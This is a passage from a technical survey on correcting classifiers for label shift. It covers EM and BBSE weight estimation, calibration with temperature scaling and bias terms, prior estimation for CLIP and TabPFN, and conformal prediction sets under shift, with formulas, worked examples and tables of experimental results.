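| 90% | −91.4 to −91.9 | +1.6 to +2.1 |

A loss of more than 91 points means that accuracy after correction was below 9%. Alexandari and colleagues suspect that rare classes cause the failure, because EM divides by the source prior. If a class makes up 0.5% of the source but the classifier's outputs for it average 2%, the first round of EM multiplies its prior by four. For a class that makes up half of the source, the same bias of 1.5 percentage points would raise the prior by only 3%.

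On images of objects and digits, Zhang and colleagues got more accurate weights with counted labels than with average outputs. With temperature scaling and very uneven target proportions on CIFAR-10, the mean squared error of EM's weights was 0.0025 with counted labels and 0.0095 with average outputs. This may not be a direct test of the repair, because they describe changing the final division, which turns the estimated target prior into a weight. The repair also changes the source prior that EM uses in every round. In both studies, using counted labels instead of average outputs made little or no difference after calibration with a separate bias term for each class.

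Stopping EM early would limit the damage from a false shift. Saerens and Decaestecker note that EM sometimes exaggerates the adjustment, and they suggest early stopping as a possible remedy. In the example, one round would give 57.5% instead of 64%. But stopping early would also leave a real shift undercorrected.

It is safer to check for bias directly by comparing each class's average predicted probability with its share of the held-out source labels. Running EM on the same data also works if the source prior comes from label counts, because any weight far from 1 is then a warning. With the repair, which sets the source prior to the average predicted probabilities instead, EM returns weights of exactly 1 on those data however biased the probabilities are, so it can no longer detect the bias.

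### Correct weights can still lower accuracy

Correcting with the true class weights can still do harm if the classifier is underconfident. Suppose that half of the source patients are ill and that a test is positive for 95% of the ill and 5% of the healthy. The classifier outputs 0.70 after a positive test and 0.30 after a negative one, but the true source probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. Only 20% of the target patients are ill, so the correction divides the odds of illness by four.

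| | Positive test | Negative test | Accuracy in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| True target probability of illness | 0.83 | 0.01 | 95% |
| Uncorrected output | 0.70 | 0.30 | 95% |
| Output corrected with the true weights | 0.37 | 0.10 | 80% |

After the correction, the classifier labels everyone as healthy. BBSE would find the true weights here, so accurate weights do not prevent this failure. The correction improves the average log loss from 0.40 to 0.31, because most patients are healthy and now get lower probabilities of illness. A developer who checked only log loss would miss the fall in accuracy.

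The correction adds the same number to the log-odds for positive and negative tests, so it cannot change the gap between them. That gap should be 5.9, but the classifier's is only 1.7, so no other weights would give the right probabilities. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) makes the same point about corrections that only change the bias terms, which are not enough to fix miscalibrated probabilities even without label shift.

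Alexandari and colleagues chose not to report accuracy for outputs corrected with BBSE or RLLS weights. They explain that this correction can lower accuracy if the outputs are uncalibrated, and that readers might wrongly blame the weight estimators. To check whether correction lowers accuracy, developers can resample labelled source data to the expected target proportions and compare accuracy with and without correction. In the example, this test would reveal the fall from 95% to 80% before the classifier was used on patients.

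Correct weights also cannot add information that the classifier's outputs lack. In *MASH-Bench*, Sharma and Sharma (2026) trained models to sort US mass shootings into severity classes by number of victims. On three curated databases, the models identified 68% to 89% of the incidents in the most severe class. On a fourth, the Gun Violence Archive, they identified an average of 20%, and only about one in 2,500 of their predictions of that class was correct. Correcting the posteriors with the archive's true class proportions did not solve the problem.

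This result is not surprising, because the archive has no data on the setting of the shooting or on the attacker's age, gender, race or mental health. When Sharma and Sharma hid these five features in the curated databases, the models no longer identified any of the most severe incidents there. The missing data also change $p(x|y)$, so the label shift assumption does not hold. And since the most severe class makes up less than 0.2% of the archive, a correct adjustment should make the models predict it less often. The result is therefore a poor test of the formula, but it shows that knowing the true proportions is not enough for the correction to work.

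### EM on news stories with up to 37 classes

Saerens and colleagues (2002) concluded that correction always improved accuracy in their experiments, which all had two classes, when the class proportions had changed. *A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment* (Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani, 2020) reports a much wider test of EM, with 143,500 runs on a collection of Reuters news stories.

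Esuli and colleagues used the 37 topics with at least 2,000 stories each. For every run, they drew 1,000 training stories and 1,000 test stories, choosing the class proportions at random for each set. The two-class runs compared one topic with all the others, and the remaining runs used 5, 10, 20 or 37 topics. The classifiers were support vector machines, logistic regression, naive Bayes and random forests. They calibrated all four with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the scores, and also tested uncalibrated versions of all except the support vector machines.

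The table shows averages over the classifiers. The error in the priors ranges from 0 to 1, and its value before EM comes from counting the predicted classes. An increase in the Brier score means that EM made the probabilities worse.

| Classes | Error in priors, calibrated: before → after EM | Change in Brier score, calibrated | Error in priors, uncalibrated: before → after EM | Change in Brier score, uncalibrated |
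|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.009 → 0.005 | −28% | 0.046 → 0.079 | +7% |
| 5 | 0.008 → 0.009 | −6% | 0.014 → 0.023 | +20% |
| 10 | 0.015 → 0.022 | +28% | 0.016 → 0.044 | +35% |
| 20 | 0.021 → 0.049 | +57% | 0.021 → 0.091 | +44% |
| 37 | 0.022 → 0.077 | +72% | 0.021 → 0.137 | +42% |

EM clearly helped when there were two classes and the classifier's outputs were calibrated. With ten or more classes, it made both the estimated priors and the posterior probabilities less accurate, even after calibration. EM can also improve the posterior probabilities while making the estimated priors worse. For uncalibrated random forests with two classes, it lowered the Brier score by 28% but more than doubled the error in the estimated priors.

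The main symptom was that EM gave many classes a prior of zero. Esuli and colleagues used normalised entropy, which is 1 if all classes are equally common, to measure how evenly the stories were spread over the classes. With 37 classes, the true value averaged 0.94, and EM's estimates averaged 0.41. EM also became slower with more classes, averaging 17 rounds for two classes and 415 for 37 when the classifiers were calibrated. With 37 classes, EM had not converged after 1,000 rounds in 9% of runs with calibrated classifiers and 43% of runs with uncalibrated ones.

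EM did better when the shift was larger, because there was more to gain from correcting it. With five classes, this trend implies that EM helped under larger shifts and did harm under smaller ones, although Esuli and colleagues write the opposite in one sentence. They recommend EM only when the classifier is calibrated, there are no more than about five classes, and the shift is large.

The limit of five classes is probably too strict as a general rule. With 1,000 training stories and 37 classes, the average class had only 27 examples to cover both training and calibration, and many had fewer. The experiments therefore can't separate the effect of many classes from that of few examples per class. Esuli and colleagues also took the source priors from counted labels, so some of the damage may have come from false shifts. Alexandari and colleagues had far more data per class when classifying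 images into 100 classes, and EM raised accuracy by about 14 percentage points under a large shift even without calibration.

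## Calibrating the classifier before correcting it

Many of the failures in the previous section come from outputs that are biased or have the wrong confidence. Developers can often fix both problems without retraining by using held-out source data to fit a simple function that turns the classifier's outputs into better probabilities. They then estimate the class weights and use these weights to correct the calibrated outputs.

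### Temperatures and bias terms

The usual methods for neural networks adjust the logits $z_i$ before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number $T$:

$$\hat p(i|x) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the network less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. The most probable class stays the same. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier $W_i$ and its own bias term $b_i$:

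$$\hat p(i|x) = \frac{e^{W_i z_i + b_i}}{\sum_j e^{W_j z_j + b_j}}$$

Alexandari and colleagues proposed a method in between, *bias-corrected temperature scaling* (BCTS), which has one temperature and a bias term for each class:

$$\hat p(i|x) = \frac{e^{z_i/T + b_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T + b_j}}$$

All three methods fit their parameters by minimising log loss on the held-out data. With 100 classes, temperature scaling has one parameter, BCTS has 101, and vector scaling has 200. With two classes, BCTS is the same as Platt scaling.

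The bias terms matter because a temperature alone cannot correct a network's bias towards some classes. In the earlier example of a false shift, the classifier output 95% and 20% when the true source risks were 90% and 10%. The best temperature is 1.01, which leaves the outputs almost unchanged. BCTS also subtracts 0.79 from the log-odds of illness, which gives exactly 90% and 10%.

Adding $b_i$ to a logit is the same operation as posterior correction with a class weight of $e^{b_i}$. BCTS therefore treats the network as if it had learned from the wrong class proportions, and uses the held-out labels to undo that. At the minimum of the log loss, the derivative with respect to each bias term is zero:

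$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^n \hat p(i|x_k) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^n \mathbf{1}\{y_k = i\} = 0$$

The average predicted probability of each class then equals its share of the held-out labels. This is the condition under which EM estimates no shift when there is none. It also explains why, after BCTS or vector scaling, EM was equally accurate on the retina photographs whether its source priors came from counted labels or from average outputs.

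### When maximum likelihood finds the right weights

Garg and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood is consistent, meaning that its estimate approaches the true weights as the number of target inputs grows, if two conditions hold:

1. The classifier is calibrated for the whole vector of probabilities.
2. Its soft confusion matrix is invertible.

As explained earlier, the likelihood is then correct for the output vector $s$, even if the outputs are far from the true posteriors. Maximising the expected log-likelihood is the same as minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the target distribution of outputs, $q(s)$, to the distribution that the weights imply, $\sum_y w(y)\,p(s,y)$. The true weights make this divergence zero. Other weights could do so only if some linear combination of the distributions $p(s|y)$, with coefficients not all zero, were zero everywhere, which the second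 condition rules out.

To see why, note that calibration lets us replace the class indicator in the soft confusion matrix with the predicted probability:

$$C_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_p\big[s_i\,\mathbf{1}\{y=j\}\big] = \mathbb{E}_p[s_i s_j]$$

This matrix is invertible unless some fixed weighted sum of the predicted probabilities is zero for every input. That would happen if a classifier always gave influenza and a cold the same probability. Such a classifier could be perfectly calibrated, but its outputs would contain no information about which of the two had become more common.

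In practice, the calibration function comes from a limited number of held-out examples. Under standard regularity conditions, Garg and colleagues' bound from the previous section then becomes

$$\|\hat w - w\| \lesssim \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt m} + \frac{1}{\sqrt n} + \mathcal{E}_{\min}\right)$$

for $m$ target inputs and $n$ held-out source examples. The last two terms take the place of the calibration error, and $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ is the smallest calibration error that the chosen method could reach with unlimited data. In the diagnostic test example, no temperature brings it below about 0.09, while BCTS reaches zero.

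The denominator $\sigma$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathbb{E}_q[s s^\top]$, the matrix of average products of predicted probabilities in the target. If a class is missing from the target, $\sigma$ can be zero even when the corresponding source matrix is invertible, and the bound then provides no guarantee.

A developer cannot easily confirm the first condition, because checking the whole vector requires many examples for each combination of probabilities. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* describes this as a somewhat circular gap between theory and practice. The theory explains why calibrated maximum likelihood works well but assumes a kind of calibration that is hard to guarantee.

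### BBSE as a coarse kind of calibration

A confusion matrix can also calibrate a classifier. If 75% of the source patients whom a classifier labels as ill are ill, replacing its output for each of them with 0.75 gives calibrated probabilities. More generally, if inputs are grouped by any feature of the classifier's output, the class frequencies in each group are calibrated predictions for the inputs in that group.

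Garg and colleagues use this to relate BBSE to maximum likelihood. Suppose we replace each output with the frequencies of the true classes among examples with the same predicted class, and then maximise the likelihood. If the BBSE weights are all non-negative, this gives the same result as BBSE, because those weights reproduce the observed prediction rates exactly and no others can fit better. The two methods therefore differ mainly in how much of the classifier's output they keep.

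Suppose a calibrated classifier outputs illness probabilities of 0.95, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.05, each for a quarter of the source patients. The hard confusion matrix merges the first two groups, which average 0.75, and the last two, which average 0.25. If half of 1,000 target patients are ill, BBSE estimates the prevalence with a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, even if its confusion matrix is exact. Maximum likelihood with the original outputs has a standard error of 2.5 points. BBSE would need 64% more target patients to match that precision.

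Garg and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, with 100 random datasets for each size of shift. Maximum likelihood with BCTS had a mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower than BBSE's, and its advantage was largest under severe shifts. When they gave maximum likelihood only the coarse probabilities from the confusion matrix, it did about as well as BBSE. On the artificial data, they also merged the true posteriors into different numbers of bins. More bins raised $\sigma$ and lowered the error, as the bound predicts. But with estimated posteriors, too many bins would leave few examples in each and make the calibration worse.

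### Correction preserves calibration

If a classifier is calibrated in the source, correcting it with the true weights makes it calibrated in the target. Take all inputs with the output vector $s$. Calibration means that $p(y|s) = s_y$, and label shift implies $q(s|y) = p(s|y)$, as before. Applying Bayes' rule to $s$ instead of $x$ gives

$$q(y|s) = \frac{w(y)\,p(y|s)}{\sum_j w(j)\,p(j|s)} = \frac{w(y)\,s_y}{\sum_j w(j)\,s_j}$$

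The right-hand side is the corrected output, so among target examples with the same source output, each class occurs with exactly the frequency given by the corrected output. If a class has disappeared from the target, several source outputs may lead to the same corrected output, but the frequencies are right for each source output and therefore for all of them together.

Calibration and correction do not reduce the grouping part of the excess risk, because both use only the classifier's output. If a classifier outputs the source prevalence for every patient, correction only changes that output to the target prevalence. Such a classifier lacks what Sun and colleagues call sharpness, which they measure by how much the actual class frequency varies between outputs.

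### Tests on images and retina photographs

Alexandari and colleagues compared the calibration methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the retina photographs. For the first three datasets, they held out 10,000 training images for calibration and the confusion matrices. They simulated shifts by drawing the target proportions from a Dirichlet distribution. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they also set the share of one class to 1% or 90% and divided the rest equally. For the retina photographs, the target was 50% or 90% healthy, as before. They ran each setting on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 100 times, ten for each of ten separately trained networks.

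The table shows the median squared error of the weights on CIFAR-10 under the most severe Dirichlet shift ($\alpha = 0.1$), with 8,000 held-out examples and 8,000 target inputs. BBSE and RLLS use soft confusion matrices. "Vector scaling, no bias" has a multiplier for each class but no bias terms.

| Calibration | EM | BBSE | RLLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00795 | 0.00092 | 0.00090 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.00693 | 0.00091 | 0.00090 |
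| Vector scaling, no bias | 0.00075 | 0.00098 | 0.00094 |
| BCTS | 0.00022 | 0.00104 | 0.00093 |
| Vector scaling | 0.00020 | 0.00103 | 0.00091 |

EM's error was almost nine times BBSE's without calibration, but less than a quarter of BBSE's lowest error after calibration with BCTS. Calibration made little difference to BBSE and RLLS, as expected, because both measure the classifier's errors directly.

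Temperature scaling was a risky substitute for BCTS. When one class made up 90% of the CIFAR-10 target, temperature scaling raised EM's error from 0.038 to 0.042, while BCTS lowered it to 0.0007. Separate multipliers without bias terms worked fairly well on CIFAR-10. But on the retina photographs, with 90% healthy retinas and 1,500 examples, they raised EM's error from 0.057 to 0.080, while BCTS lowered it to 0.010.

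The advantage of calibrated EM depends on the size of the shift and of the sample. Under the mildest shift on CIFAR-10 ($\alpha = 10$), EM with BCTS and uncalibrated BBSE had the same error, 0.00047. On CIFAR-100 with 10,000 examples and the same $\alpha$, RLLS had a lower error than EM after BCTS (0.073 versus 0.088). With only 500 retina photographs for calibration and half of the target retinas healthy, EM's weights had a lower error without calibration (0.35) than with BCTS (0.40) or vector scaling (0.53). Five hundred photographs is a small sample for estimating the bias terms for the rare grades of disease.

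Accuracy improved less than the weights did. The next table shows the median increase in accuracy over the uncorrected network, in percentage points, using the largest sample for each dataset.

| Calibration before EM | CIFAR-10, $\alpha = 0.1$ | CIFAR-100, $\alpha = 0.1$ | Retina, 50% healthy | Retina, 90% healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 14.2 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.5 | 24.9 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
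| Vector scaling, no bias | 5.8 | 24.6 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| BCTS | 5.8 | 24.3 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Vector scaling | 5.8 | 24.5 | 4.6 | 3.7 |

On CIFAR-10, reducing the weight error by 97% added less than half a percentage point to accuracy, because EM's uncalibrated weights were already good enough for most images. On the retina photographs, BCTS more than doubled the gain.

The CIFAR-100 gains may be unreliable. EM with vector scaling raised accuracy by 21 points even with $\alpha = 10$, where all 100 classes keep roughly equal shares. Making no correction, which means setting every weight to 1, would give an expected squared error in the weights of about 0.099 here, and EM's error was 0.090. Such a small improvement in the weights can hardly produce a 21-point gain, so the uncorrected baseline may have had a problem.

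### Choosing a calibration method by log loss

Temperature scaling became popular partly because it did well on *expected calibration error*. This measure sorts predictions into bins by their highest class probability, then averages the gap between that probability and the accuracy in each bin. It leaves out the probabilities of all other classes, even though posterior correction may multiply them by large weights.

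Alexandari and colleagues found that log loss was a better guide than expected calibration error for choosing a calibration method. With 2,000 calibration examples on CIFAR-10, vector scaling had a slightly higher expected calibration error than temperature scaling (1.18 against 1.07 percentage points) but a lower log loss (0.276 against 0.292). They then selected a method for each run by one measure or the other, using unshifted source data. When one class made up 90% of the CIFAR-10 target and there were 8,000 examples, selecting by expected calibration error led to a median weight error about 59 times as large as selecting by log loss. Under the mildest Dirichlet shift, the accuracy gain was 0.24 points when selecting by expected calibration error and 0.84 when selecting by log loss. Selecting by log loss usually did at least as well, with a few exceptions.

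Excess risk splits into a calibration part and a grouping part. Temperature scaling and BCTS never merge different outputs, so they leave the grouping part unchanged. If one has a lower log loss than the other on the same network, the whole difference is in the calibration part, which covers every class. Developers can measure log loss on held-out source data before they have any target inputs, but those data should be separate from the calibration examples.

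### Rankings in 2025 and 2026

In the comparisons described earlier, Kimura (2025) and Zhang and colleagues (2026) both found that maximum likelihood did better than BBSE or RLLS, but worse than the new method each study proposed. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with very uneven target proportions, that ranking depended on calibrating the classifier with bias terms.

These results don't show which method is best, because both studies used standard image datasets with simulated shifts and neither compared the two new methods with each other. Calibrated EM remains a sensible default, with BBSE or RLLS as a check when there are too few held-out examples to calibrate well.

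### Recalibration with guarantees

Methods such as BCTS can fail if the true relationship between outputs and class frequencies doesn't fit their formula. Binning avoids this assumption. It groups held-out examples with similar outputs and replaces each output with the class frequencies in its bin. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* proves that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the frequencies in every bin satisfy

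$$\|\hat\pi_b - \pi_b\|_1 \le \frac{2}{\sqrt{N_b}}\sqrt{\frac12\log\frac{M\,2^k}{\delta}}$$

where $\pi_b$ and $\hat\pi_b$ are the true and observed class frequencies in bin $b$, $N_b$ is its number of examples, $M$ is the number of bins and $k$ is the number of classes. With two classes, ten bins and 1,000 examples in each, all the probabilities are within 5.5 percentage points of the truth with 90% confidence. With many classes, the bins have to cover all combinations of probabilities, and most would contain too few examples for a useful guarantee.

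Posterior correction applies to bins in the same way as to individual outputs. The error of the corrected frequencies is at most

$$2\kappa\,\|\hat\pi_b - \pi_b\|_1 + \frac{2\max_y|\hat w(y) - w(y)|}{w_{\min}}$$

where $w_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero weight and $\kappa$ is the largest weight divided by the smallest non-zero one. If the prevalence falls from 50% to 20%, $\kappa$ is 4, and the guarantee of 5.5 points becomes 44 points even with exact weights. This is too pessimistic by at least a factor of two, since with two classes the correction can magnify an error at most $\kappa$ times. Using BBSE for the weights avoids the circular requirement for calibrated outputs, so the guarantee can cover the whole procedure.

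Sun and colleagues analyse how many bins to use with two classes. Using more bins distinguishes more patients but leaves fewer examples in each bin. If the true frequency rises smoothly with the output, the best number of bins grows as $n^{1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of examples, or about ten bins for 1,000 examples. The mean squared error then falls as $n^{-2/3}$. Correcting for label shift afterwards adds an error of order $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of target examples.

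The simulation shifted prevalence from 50% to 10% and used a classifier that was far too cautious. It included 1,000 labelled source examples and 100 labelled target examples, which were used to estimate the new prevalence. The error is the mean squared distance from the best possible target probability given the classifier's output.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Recalibrate on the source, no correction | 0.019 |
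| Correct for the shift, no recalibration | 0.026 |
| Recalibrate on the target only | 0.051 |
| Recalibrate on the source, then correct | 0.003 |

Recalibrating from scratch on the target did worst because 100 examples allowed only a few wide bins. The combination works better because the source data determine the shape of the calibration function, and the target data are needed only to estimate one prevalence. Unlabelled target inputs can also be used to estimate that prevalence, and Sun and colleagues argue that the error then falls at the same rate.

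### Prediction sets under label shift

*Conformal prediction* builds prediction sets, such as the 90% sets described earlier, without requiring calibrated outputs. It gives each held-out example a score that is high if the classifier ranked the true class low. It then finds the threshold that 90% of the scores fall below. The set for a new input contains every class whose score is below that threshold.

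Label shift breaks the guarantee. Suppose that the threshold covers 98% of healthy patients and 82% of ill ones, which averages 90% when the classes are equally common. If 80% of the target patients are ill, coverage falls to 85%. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* restores it by counting each held-out example in proportion to its class weight. For a candidate class $y$, the threshold is the smallest $\tau$ that satisfies

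$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n w(y_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{r_i \le \tau\}}{\sum_{i=1}^n w(y_i) + w(y)} \ge 0.9$$

where $r_i$ is the score of held-out example $i$. The extra $w(y)$ in the denominator allows for the new input, whose true score is unknown. If no held-out score is high enough, the set includes the class automatically.

With the true weights, coverage is at least 90% for any sample size and any classifier. With estimated weights, this version guarantees 90% coverage only as the data used to estimate them grows without limit, and only under a mild condition on the scores. The confidence regions described earlier for the weights give a guarantee for finite samples.

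One can also set a separate threshold for each class so that the sets cover 90% of its members. Coverage is then at least 90% whatever the target proportions, and no weights need to be estimated. However, this makes the sets larger when the classes overlap, and it requires enough held-out examples of every class. A class with fewer than nine examples appears in every set, because no threshold can exclude it at the 90% level.

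Weighting also works when the outcome is a number instead of a class. In *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift*, Choi (2026) simulated shifts towards higher outcomes and used known weights. Under the largest shift, unweighted intervals covered 83.9% of outcomes, while all the weighted methods covered 90%. Correcting the model's predictions changed the width of the intervals but not their coverage. With 2,000 training examples and five features, multiplying the predicted distribution by the weights, as in posterior correction, gave the narrowest intervals. With 50 examples and 50 features, adjusting the model's parameters made the intervals up to 43% narrower, because the predicted distribution was too uncertain for the simple correction to work well.

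## Unknown training proportions, drifting proportions and changed classes

Posterior correction requires the class proportions in the training data, which the user of a pretrained model often can't find out. Even if the user knows them, an estimate of the target proportions may be out of date a month later, and it may be wrong from the start if the members of a class no longer look as they did in training.

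### The proportions implied by a pretrained model

CLIP is an image model trained on captioned pictures from the web. To use it as a classifier, a user supplies a list of class names. CLIP scores how well a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" fits the image, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The web has far more pictures of some things than of others, so these probabilities favour the common ones. Posterior correction could remove this bias, but it requires the training proportions, and few users can see the training data.

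Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Logit Adjustment*, recover the missing proportions from a small labelled sample. The share of class $i$ in the training data equals the average posterior of class $i$ over those data. Splitting that average by true class gives

$$p(i) = \sum_j P_{ij}\,p(j), \qquad P_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x|j)}\big[p(i|x)\big]$$

Under label shift, images of class $j$ have the same distribution in the labelled sample as in the training data. So we can estimate $P_{ij}$ by averaging the model's probability for class $i$ over the labelled images of class $j$, whatever the class proportions in the labelled sample.

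Suppose that 80% of the training images showed cats and 20% showed dogs, and that the model uses only the shape of the ears. Pointed ears appear in 90% of cat pictures and 10% of dog pictures. A model that learned the true posterior gives "cat" a probability of 97% for pointed ears and 31% for other ears. Its average probability for "cat" is 91% on cat pictures and 37% on dog pictures, so the share of cats must satisfy

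$$p(\text{cat}) = 0.906\,p(\text{cat}) + 0.374\,\big[1 - p(\text{cat})\big]$$

The solution is 80%. Averaging the model's probabilities over a balanced sample, a simpler approach, would give only 64%.

The matrix $P$ describes a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities. Each step starts from a class, picks a random image of that class, and draws the next class from the model's probabilities for the image. The long-run share of visits to each class is the chain's *stationary distribution*, which solves the equation. To find it, Zhu and colleagues start from equal shares and multiply by $P$ until the result stops changing. In the example, the share of cats rises from 50% to 64%, 72% and then 75%, and approaches 80%.

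The method assumes the model's outputs are the true training posteriors. If the model were overconfident and doubled all its log-odds, the estimate would be 75%. Removing the bias toward cats would then require dividing the odds by 16, but a correction based on the 75% estimate would divide them by only 3.

The method is also less reliable when the classes are very easy to tell apart. The chain then almost never leaves the class it started from, so a small error in $P$ can change the stationary distribution a lot. The resulting error does little harm, because the outputs are close to 0 or 1 and the correction hardly changes them.

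For $N$ labelled images of each of $k$ classes, Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the sum of the absolute errors is at most

$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{k^2}{2N}\log\frac{2k^2}{\delta}}$$

with an unspecified constant $c$. For 1,000 classes, 16 images of each and 90% confidence, the square root is about 725, although the error can never exceed 2. The bound shows how the error falls with $N$, but gives no useful guarantee for a dataset of that size.

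The experiments are more encouraging. Zhu and colleagues trained networks on two CIFAR-10 classes with shares between 10% and 90%, then estimated those shares from the test set. Their estimates were close to the true shares, while those from simple averaging were far off. For CLIP, they used 16 labelled images per class and corrected for equal class proportions, which raised average accuracy on 11 datasets from 59.1% to 62.0%. An alternative that searches for the prior whose removal gives the fewest errors on the labelled images reached 60.7%. Estimates from a small CLIP model also improved the accuracy of two larger ones on ImageNet, by 1.1 and 0.8 percentage points, as expected if the preference for some classes comes from shared training data.

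Fine-tuning CLIP on labelled images does not remove the preference. Zhu and colleagues sorted the ImageNet classes by their estimated training shares and found that a fine-tuned model was right about 83.6% of images in the most common third of classes and 77.3% in the rarest third. Subtracting the log priors from the logits of both the original and the fine-tuned model, then adding the results, raised accuracy on the rarest third to 78.7% and overall accuracy from 81.3% to 82.8%. Adding logits gives correct probabilities only if the two models' outputs are independent within each class. That is doubtful when one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, so the combined model may be more accurate but overconfident.

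The implied prior also depends on the kind of image. Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of dogs and cats, but most of the sketches show dogs. A model used to sort sketches then needs a correction based on the proportions among the training sketches, so a count over all training images would give the wrong prior even if someone published it. Estimating the prior from labelled sketches gives the one needed for the correction.

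*Enhancing Zero-Shot Vision Models by Label-Free Prompt Distribution Learning and Bias Correcting* (Zhu, Zhu et al., 2024) solves the same equation without labels. The method treats the model's predicted classes as the true ones, estimates the prior, corrects the model, and repeats with the new predictions. This can settle on a wrong prior. In the example with the ears, the model labels every animal with pointed ears a cat and every other animal a dog. The average probability of "cat" is then 97% among supposed cats and 31% among supposed dogs, which gives a cat share of 92% instead of 80%. Correcting for 92% leaves all the predicted classes unchanged, so the procedure stops there. The full method beat earlier ones by an average of 2.6 percentage points on ten datasets, but it has other components, so this figure doesn't show how much the prior correction contributed.

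### Tabular models that read the training data as context

TabPFN is a pretrained model for tables, such as patient records. The user supplies labelled rows as context along with the unlabelled rows to classify, and the model predicts the missing labels in one pass without changing its parameters. The relevant training proportions are the class proportions in the context, which the user can count. There is no training loss to reweight, so the user must change either the context or the output to correct for a change in proportions.

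*Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar, 2026) compared the options on 11 two-class datasets. The rare class made up 5% to 30% of the context and half of the test data. "Moved threshold" means predicting the rare class whenever its probability exceeds its share of the context, which gives the same decisions as correcting the posterior for equal class proportions.

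| Method | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy on the worse class |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 71.0% | 44.6% |
| Moved threshold | 79.3% | 72.9% |
| Discarding common examples | 77.9% | 73.7% |
| Duplicating rare examples | 62.1% | 25.9% |

Duplicating examples did worse than making no correction. McDowell and colleagues think this is because TabPFN fits the repeated rows too closely. Discarding examples from common classes did nearly as well as moving the threshold. It also makes predictions take less computation, because TabPFN's computation grows with the square of the context size.

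They found that the best threshold was close to the rare class's share of the context, which suggests that TabPFN's probabilities were roughly right for the context and needed only the usual correction. They describe TabPFN as biased towards the common class when the context is unbalanced, but a model with perfect posteriors for such a context would show the same apparent bias on the balanced test data.

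Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Label Shift in Tabular In-Context Learning via Test-Time Posterior Adjustment*, propose a correction called DistPFN that does not estimate the target proportions at all. It squares each probability, divides by the class's share of the context, and rescales:

$$\tilde p(y|x) \propto \frac{\hat p(y|x)^2}{p(y)}$$

DistPFN applies posterior correction but uses the model's prediction for each row in place of the target prior. Suppose 20% of the patients in TabPFN's context are ill and TabPFN gives a new patient a 40% probability of illness. DistPFN raises it to 64%. Logit adjustment, which assumes equally common classes, would raise it to 73%.

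DistPFN predicts the class with the largest $\hat p(y|x)/\sqrt{p(y)}$. It therefore makes the same decisions as posterior correction for a target whose class proportions are proportional to the square roots of those in the context. In this example, that amounts to assuming that 33% of the target patients are ill, regardless of the test data. If illness had become rarer instead, DistPFN would move the decisions in the wrong direction. Squaring also makes the probabilities too extreme if the original ones were calibrated. If the true prevalence were 33%, the patient's risk would be 57%, but DistPFN gives 64%.

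Lee and colleagues tested DistPFN on 253 datasets. They simulated shifts by resampling the training data to favour rare classes, at six strengths, and left the test data unchanged. A variant, DistPFN-T, softens the squared term by an amount that depends on how far the prediction is from the context proportions.

| Method | Accuracy, no shift | Accuracy, average over six strengths | Accuracy, strongest shift |
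|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-v2, uncorrected | 81.8% | 77.5% | 72.7% |
| EM | 80.1% | 78.6% | |
| BBSE | 80.5% | 78.9% | |
| DistPFN | 81.8% | 78.9% | 76.9% |
| DistPFN-T | 81.8% | 79.2% | 77.6% |
| Correction with true test proportions | 81.8% | 79.6% | 78.4% |

On shifted data, DistPFN was no better on average than BBSE, but unlike EM and BBSE, it didn't reduce average accuracy when there was no shift. The strong shifts in this benchmark favor DistPFN because they make classes that dominate the training data rare in the test data, as it assumes. A fairer test would include targets where the common class becomes even more common.

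### Class proportions that keep changing

A hospital's mix of patients changes with the seasons, and a fraud detector's mix of cases changes as criminals switch methods. *Online label shift* models this situation as a sequence of unlabelled batches, where the class proportions $q_t(y)$ may change between batches but $p(x|y)$ stays fixed. The classifier has to predict the labels in each batch before the next one arrives.

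A common measure of success is *regret*, the extra loss compared with some reference. Static regret uses the best single classifier for the whole sequence as its reference. Dynamic regret uses the best classifier for each step:

$$\sum_{t=1}^T \Big[R_t(f_t) - \min_f R_t(f)\Big]$$

where $R_t$ is the expected loss under the proportions at step $t$ and $f_t$ is the classifier in use. Suppose that a disease affects 10% of patients in one month and 50% in the next, in alternation. A hospital that always corrects for 30% may do as well as any fixed choice and have almost no static regret. But its dynamic regret can be as high as 0.10 in log loss per patient, and it never shrinks.

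To lower dynamic regret, the hospital has to decide how much old data to use. Suppose it uses the earlier classifier, which flags 90% of the ill and 20% of the healthy, and sees 100 patients a day, about 10% of them ill. One day's data give BBSE a standard error of 6.3 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. Averaging over 25 days lowers it to 1.3 points, but if the prevalence is rising by 0.2 points a day, the average is 2.4 points behind. At that rate, the best window is about 13 days, with a typical error of 2.1 points.

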